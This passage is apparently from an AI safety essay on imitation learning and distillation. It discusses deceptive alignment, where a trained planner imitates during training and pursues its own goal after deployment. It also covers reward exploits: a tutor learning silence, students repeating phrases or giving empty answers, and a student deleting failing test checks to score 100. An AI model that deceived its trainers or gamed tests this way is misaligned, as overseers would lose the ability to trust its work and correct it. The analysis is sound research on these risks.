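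This reply depends on the teacher being human. Cohen and Hutter consider a data set that contains only optimal actions, but doubt that anyone could build one, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal. A clairvoyant planner can identify them, as Belady's rule does when it gives the optimal eviction at every step of a recorded workload. A student that can only evict items from a cache is harmless even if it becomes a perfect planner. But if a student had a wide range of actions and a near-optimal planner as its teacher, the reply's main premise would no longer hold.

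The best-known objection is *deceptive alignment*, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A trained model might contain a planner with its own goal. The planner would detect that it is in training, imitate well so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue its goal once people rely on the model. During training, this model would look the same as an honest imitator.

Cohen and Hutter have two replies. First, the planner would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and will still exist after the next training update. Training does not favour these beliefs, because a planner without them would predict human actions just as well. Second, the planner's only useful job during training is to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so updates should gradually remove the planner or put its parameters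 to better use. Cohen and Hutter don't consider the second reply decisive, because it depends on the network's design and is harder to apply if the planner and the imitating part share parameters. They also point out that the original examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning.

Their point about beliefs is less convincing for language models, because the training text includes descriptions of how developers train and deploy them. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 acted on what it had read about its grader, but it did so most strongly after a lot of reinforcement learning. The tests are therefore not evidence that imitation alone produces a planner with its own goals.

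Cohen and Hutter answer four other arguments:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a predictor needs a part that directs its attention, and that this part might seize resources to improve its predictions. They reply that its choices have only ever affected the computation around it, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world.
- In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a program able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and might use it for its own ends. The reply is that the program computes a plan in order to predict a person, and nothing has to carry out the plan on the planner's behalf.
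- In 2016 Paul Christiano raised the possibility that a predictor would take seriously a strange explanation of its data, in which distant intelligent beings broadcast the data and plan to insert a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same data have a simpler explanation without the beings.
- Gwern Branwen wrote a story in 2022 in which a model that imitates text decides that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human author it imitates would not know a plan that works in the real world.

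The reply to Branwen works well when the concern is world domination, but such a model could still do smaller harms if its output controls real tools.

### Students that cannot match their teacher

Christiano's simpler objection in *Against mimicry* is that knowing a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do" is little reassurance if the student can't do what the teacher does. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

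The robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Its behaviour then matches the person's with probability 0.05, whereas slow stacking never matches. Under the reverse KL divergence used in on-policy distillation, constant failure has a loss of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0. People want the robot to stack slowly, but any chance of doing so makes the loss infinite, because the person never stacks slowly.

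Christiano's fallback is to maximise some quantity, such as a reward inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces what the person intended. Value imitation would also help, because the student would learn from its labels that a carefully placed block leads to a finished pile. Each of these fixes makes it less certain that the student will do only what its teacher would.

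Imitation may also limit how capable a student can become. Cohen and Hutter accept that imitators learn to be human-like, not as competent as possible. Christiano suggests getting round this by imitating a person who has help from another AI system. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, calculated what an imperfect teacher costs a student that learns by value imitation. Suppose that the teacher's estimates of the optimal cost-to-go are off by ε, and that each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before. A student that looks one step ahead can end up worse than optimal by about γε/(1 − γ). If it instead minimises the actual cost over k steps and then relies on the teacher's estimate, the shortfall is at most about

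$$\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma^{k}}\,\varepsilon .$$

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this bound is 99 for k = 1, about 9.5 for k = 10 and about 0.6 for k = 100, ignoring constants. The method is AggreVaTe when k = 1 and ordinary reinforcement learning when k is unlimited. The extra steps that let the student improve on its teacher also let it find exploits that take several steps.

### Tying a reward maximiser to an imitator

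Many developers of language models try to get the benefits of both methods. They first train an imitator π₀ on human text, then maximise a reward R while penalising the policy's KL divergence from π₀. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(y\mid x)/\beta\big),$$

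where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the imitator would give the rewarded answer one time in a million. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies its weight by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 and the policy gives it about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰ ≈ 485 million and the policy gives it 99.8% of the time. Only an answer that the imitator would never give is safe from this.

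Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator rules out very little. Even if a person would never do something, an imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't be certain of that, so it has to give the act some probability. A reward maximiser can then amplify that probability.

Their theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the person and treats shorter programs as more probable. Adding a few lines of code to any such model produces a new one that starts maximising reward if event E ever happens. If the extra code is Δ bits long, the new model starts with at least 2^−Δ times the probability of the original. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so past data cannot distinguish them. When E happens, a reward maximiser can switch to the new behaviour, which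 adds about Δ bits of KL divergence once. For Δ = 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, even if the person would never behave that way. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The policy played a tutor and earned reward when its pupil's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the original model was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the tutor with the higher limit learned to say nothing. Establishing the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it added almost none. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 picked the original model over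 this tutor 89% of the time, and over the tutor with the lower limit 85% of the time.

In the experiment, a reward maximiser used a small budget to switch to simple, unhelpful behaviour. This does not test the theorem directly, since Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and the tutor was far too weak to plan anything dangerous. The researchers suggest tying the policy to the cautious imitator that asks for help. If the true model is among those it considers, that imitator never gives an act more probability than the person would, so a policy that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

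### What changes with a clairvoyant teacher

The argument for imitation assumes that the student does only what its teacher would do, and that the teacher would not do anything terrible. Experience of other humans supports the second assumption when the teacher is human. There is no such assurance for a planner or a policy that learned from a reward, since it may exploit that reward.

A clairvoyant teacher also weakens the first part of the argument. The student that walked across weak ice was copying something its teacher did, but the teacher would never have done it there. Krueger mentions that human demonstrators may base decisions on context that the imitator lacks, and a clairvoyant teacher does so by design.

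The guarantee for the cautious imitator also fails with a clairvoyant teacher, because it requires that the demonstrator's behaviour, given the history, not depend on who chose the earlier actions. In Swamy and colleagues' bandit it did depend on this, since the teacher's past pulls were evidence about the correct lever and the student's own pulls were not. The cautious imitator also needs to be able to query the demonstrator, and a clairvoyant teacher is unavailable after training.

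Value imitation weakens the argument further because its labels come from the reward. Suppose that a program earns one point for each test it passes, and that an honest teacher's program passes 70 out of 100. If the student deletes the failing checks inside the tests and the teacher then finishes the job as usual, the program earns 100 points. A student that imitates actions learns that the teacher wouldn't delete the checks. With value imitation, the label is 100 for deleting them and 70 for honest work, so the student learns to cheat even though its teacher never does.

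Value imitation still offers some protection against exploits that need several unusual steps. If the student must unlock the test file before editing it, unlocking earns nothing, because the label is calculated as if the honest teacher took over straight afterwards. *MONA* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard for reinforcement learning. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. It gets no credit for the later success of a plan that the overseer didn't approve of, although one-step exploits remain possible. The approval in *MONA* can come from a person, who could refuse to approve of deleting the checks, whereas a planner that computes its labels from the flawed reward would not refuse.

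### What the gradient gives credit for

The training rule of AggreVaTeD, Sun and colleagues' neural-network version of AggreVaTe, shows where this protection comes from. In round n, the student π_θ follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_n=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{t}_{\pi_n}}\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^{*}(s,a),$$

where Q* is the teacher's cost-to-go. The average is over states that the current policy π_n has already visited, and the gradient treats their distribution as fixed. An action therefore gets credit for leading to a state from which the teacher would do well. It gets no credit for leading to states where the student itself would later have a smaller loss. Within a round, the student learns as if from a fixed data set, much as in the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

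If training minimised the student's total loss over a whole episode, the gradient would have another term. Writing m_θ(s) for the loss in state s, we get

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t m_\theta(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\nabla_\theta m_\theta(s_t)+\mathbb{E}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{t'>t}m_\theta(s_{t'}).$$

The last term rewards the student for steering towards easy states, where later losses are small. Suppose a driving teacher turns left into a busy street, where the student would disagree with it on two of the next ten decisions. A right turn leads to an empty car park, where the student would always agree. If training holds the states fixed, a right turn counts as one disagreement and a left turn as none, so the student learns to turn left. If training instead minimises total disagreement, a left turn leads to two disagreements and a right turn to one, so the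 student learns to turn right.

The extra term matters even more for value imitation. If the loss in each state is the cost-to-go of the student's action minus the cost-to-go of the teacher's action, then by the performance-difference equation the losses add up to the gap in total cost between student and teacher. Minimising their sum with the extra term included is therefore ordinary reward maximisation.

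On-policy distillation for language models usually leaves the extra term out. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) explains that standard implementations treat the student's text as fixed when they compute the gradient. *MiniLLM* (2023), an early on-policy method, put the term back. According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it scales the update for each token by

$$\sum_{t'\ge t}\big[\log\pi^{*}(y_{t'})-\log\pi_\theta(y_{t'})\big]-1,$$

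which covers that token and every later one. The researchers behind *MiniLLM* then observed reward exploitation, although the only reward was agreement with the teacher. Small students in particular sometimes repeated phrases, which the teacher scored highly. The sum also favoured short answers, so students learned to give empty ones.

Repeating a phrase can reduce the total loss. For example, if ordinary prose lost 0.1 per token, 200 tokens would lose 20. Starting to repeat a phrase might add 6 to the loss, but after a few repeats both models would be almost certain what comes next, and the loss per token would fall to nearly zero. The silent tutor exploited the same kind of one-time penalty. *MiniLLM* reduced the problem by letting the teacher influence which tokens were sampled during training.

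Leaving out the extra term removes an incentive, but it doesn't stop a student from reaching easy states by accident. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the student drives off a cliff, after which its teacher is easy to imitate. The incentive can also return through the way developers choose between policies. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had a program predict two random numbers that average zero. If its prediction for one of them was above 0.5, which was a bad prediction, the other became easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training almost never led the program to exploit this. When the researchers trained many copies and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction in order to make the other number easier to predict.

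Training a program on immediate reward alone does not always make it ignore long-term benefits either. In a second test, programs trained this way were not supposed to cooperate with their future selves for long-term gain, but Q-learning ended up cooperating most of the time in three of five runs, even without selection between copies.

DAgger and AggreVaTeD both end by selecting the policy that does best in validation. This favours a student that drives to the car park if validation measures agreement with the teacher, or one that exploits the reward if validation measures reward. Choosing once among 15 policies is weak selection, much weaker than repeatedly copying the best of a large population. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that the policies from AggreVaTe-style training may not improve steadily or converge, which is why developers have to pick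 one. It also shows that a suitable penalty can stabilise training, so developers can use the last policy.
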